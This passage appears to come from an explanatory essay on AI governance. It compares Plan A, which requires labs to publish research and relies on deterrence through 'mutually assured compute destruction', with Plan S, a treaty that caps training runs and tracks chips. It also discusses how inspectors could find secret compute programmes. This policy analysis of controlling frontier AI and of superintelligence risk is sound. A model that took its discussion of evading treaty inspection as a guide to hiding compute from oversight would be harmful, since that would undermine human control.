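Under Plan A, laboratories would also have to publish their research. This would remove much of the reason to defer to AI researchers early, since a laboratory that skipped its checks to make a discovery would soon have to share it with its rivals. Other researchers could also look for errors that the laboratory's own staff had missed. However, publication can't be undone. If a published method made dangerous AI possible on modest hardware, tens of thousands of people might be able to use it, including some not bound by any agreement. Plan A predicts that most important progress will depend on huge amounts of computing power, and the plan is much weaker if that is wrong.

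Plan A aims to let alignment research get ahead while the agreement lasts, and doesn't assume that it will last forever. Meanwhile each side would deter the other from cheating partly by being able to destroy its computing centres, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. That might work between two governments, but it might not deter a laboratory that broke the rules without its government's knowledge.

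Plan S, a treaty that Lifland names as an alternative, would stop the advance towards superintelligence for much longer. Its supporters would limit the size of training runs, forbid some research, and track AI chips to find out who had enough to cheat. Laboratories could not then build more capable AIs, so they would have no successor to hand over to an AI researcher. The pressure would move to governments, each of which would have to trust that the other had no hidden programme.

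A secret programme would need chips, electricity and staff, and inspectors could look for all three. Under Plan A, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might bring its owner little advantage, because the permitted projects would be far larger and would still be improving. Under Plan S, it could slowly overtake everybody, because nobody else would be making progress. A stricter treaty therefore needs better inspection, and both plans would need inspection before either government had much reason to trust the other.
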